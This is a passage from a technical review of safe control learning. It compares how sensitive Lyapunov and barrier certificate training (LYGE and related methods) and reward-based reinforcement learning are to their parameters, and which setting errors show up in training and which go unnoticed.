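| Parameter | Default ÷ 100 | Default ÷ 10 | Default | Default × 10 | Default × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin ε (default 1) | 895 | 988 | 969 | 96 | 17 |
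| Rate λ (default about 1) | 147 | 465 | 969 | 896 | 895 |
| Weight on small policy changes (default 1,000) | 342 | 619 | 969 | 984 | 894 |

Each parameter has a usable range, but changing it by a factor of 10 in the wrong direction lowers the score sharply. The scores of 465 and 619 have standard deviations above 400 between runs, so some runs probably worked and others failed completely. The study didn't vary the weight on the goal, which differs by a factor of 10,000 between systems, or any part of PPO's reward. It therefore shows that LYGE needs tuning, but not whether it needs less tuning than PPO.

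A smaller λ makes Zhang and Fan's condition stricter, contrary to their advice that a larger λ brings the system to the goal faster but makes training harder. At λ = 0.01, V has to fall by at least 99% in a single step, and the score drops to 147. At λ = 10, V may grow almost tenfold at each step, so it no longer proves stability, yet the policy scores 896. An engineer who looked only at the score would have little reason to doubt the certificate.

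The margin ε has a similar problem. It has to cover the errors of the learned model and the gaps between recorded states. A theorem gives its minimum size, but that minimum depends on how sharply the real system can respond to small changes, which nobody knows for an unknown system. A margin of 0.1 scored highest in the test, but we can't tell from the score whether 0.1 meets the theorem's minimum. Because V is never negative, the condition also can't hold where V is below ε, so even a sufficient margin leaves out a zone around the goal. Zhang and Fan don't claim to have verified their certificates.

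LYGE depends much less on the quality of its demonstrations. On the pendulum, the demonstrations' average score ranged from 1,302 to 1,837, but the final policy always scored between 1,992 and 1,996. Worse demonstrations mostly made training longer, increasing it from about 45,000 samples with the best to about 100,000 with the worst.

### Settings that change from task to task

Where a paper has no sensitivity test, the number of settings its researchers changed between tasks gives a rough idea of how much tuning the method needs. Jin and colleagues used one learning rate, 500 samples per set and an unweighted loss for all four of their systems. They changed only the sets of states and the network sizes, which follow a fixed rule. Shi and colleagues tuned one number per system, the target size of the certified region.

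Jin and colleagues found that the tolerance didn't matter, but this is weak evidence of low sensitivity because the tolerance is used only in the check after training and can't affect the training loss.

Systems with several robots need more settings. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) gives each robot its own Lyapunov and barrier functions, whose conditions also depend on nearby robots. The loss has three weights and six margins. In the test with four robots, training starts from a hand-made controller, which adds eight settings for attraction, repulsion and the distances at which they act. For a line of vehicles, the starting policy comes from reinforcement learning, so someone still has to write a reward function.

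Zhou and colleagues compare their method with certificates that treat each robot separately, so the comparison doesn't show how reward-trained policies would perform. Their idea of reusing certificates matters more for tuning, because it is meant to let a larger group run without new training. But their theorem requires a one-to-one map from the robots in the new system to those in the old one, so as written it applies only to groups no larger than the original.

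### What a person has to set

The number of parameters matters less than what happens when one of them is wrong. When training visibly fails, the engineer loses computing time and tries again, but nobody knows to fix an unsafe policy that looks fine. The table divides the main choices in each family by whether mistakes are visible or silent. This division is approximate because the same parameter can fail visibly when set too high and silently when set too low, or the reverse.

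| Family | What a person sets | Errors that usually show | Errors that can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | Terms and weights, scales inside the terms, discount factor, rule for ending episodes, learning settings | Collision penalty so high that the policy stands still; unstable learning rate | Collision penalty somewhat too low; missing term; discount factor that shrinks distant crashes |
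| Constrained learning | Task reward, costs and their limits, step size for the multipliers | Limits that no policy can meet; multipliers that crowd out the task | Cost that omits a hazard; average that hides a dangerous starting position; too few episodes per estimate |
| Certificate training with full verification | Model, error limits, starting and unsafe sets, training region, networks, loss weights, margins, starting policy | Poor loss weights, networks, training region or starting policy | Wrong model; error limits too small; incomplete unsafe set |
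| Certificate training with a check on samples | The same, plus the number of samples and the tolerance | The same, if violations are common | All of the above, plus too few samples or a tolerance too small for their spacing |
| Barrier condition as a reward | Barrier functions, model, penalty threshold, progress weight, learning settings | Progress weight so low that vehicles stop | Progress weight too high; barrier function that ignores the limits of the brakes |
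| Certificate learned by reinforcement learning | Form of the certificate or labels for unsafe states, discount factor, thresholds, learning speeds | Learning that doesn't converge; starting policy that fails at once | Wrong threshold between safe and doomed states; dangerous states missing from the data |

Reward weights are often hardest to check when they are nearly right, because the failures they still allow are rare. In the two-route example, a policy trained with a crash penalty of 1,000 may still accept a crash risk of just under 1%. At that risk, it takes about 300 test trips to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. With a penalty of 100,000, the accepted risk is below 0.01%, and a 95% chance of seeing a crash takes about 30,000 trips.

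Full verification makes most certificate-training errors visible. If the weight on the decrease condition is too low, for example, training may leave violations, but the verifier will then find a counterexample or fail to finish instead of returning a proof. A poor choice can also give a valid certificate for a very small region, which the engineer can see by measuring the region. If the certificate is checked only on samples, a weight that is too low can leave violations between the samples, and the engineer may accept an invalid certificate.

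Even full verification can't detect a wrong model, as with the braking cart's worn brakes, but a modelling error is easier to look for than a bad reward weight. Someone else can measure the cart, test its brakes and review the list of unsafe states without training anything, whereas there is no physical quantity to compare a collision penalty with. The advantage is smaller where the model is hard to check. At a real intersection, for example, the model would have to include drivers and pedestrians, whose behaviour is harder to measure than a stopping distance.
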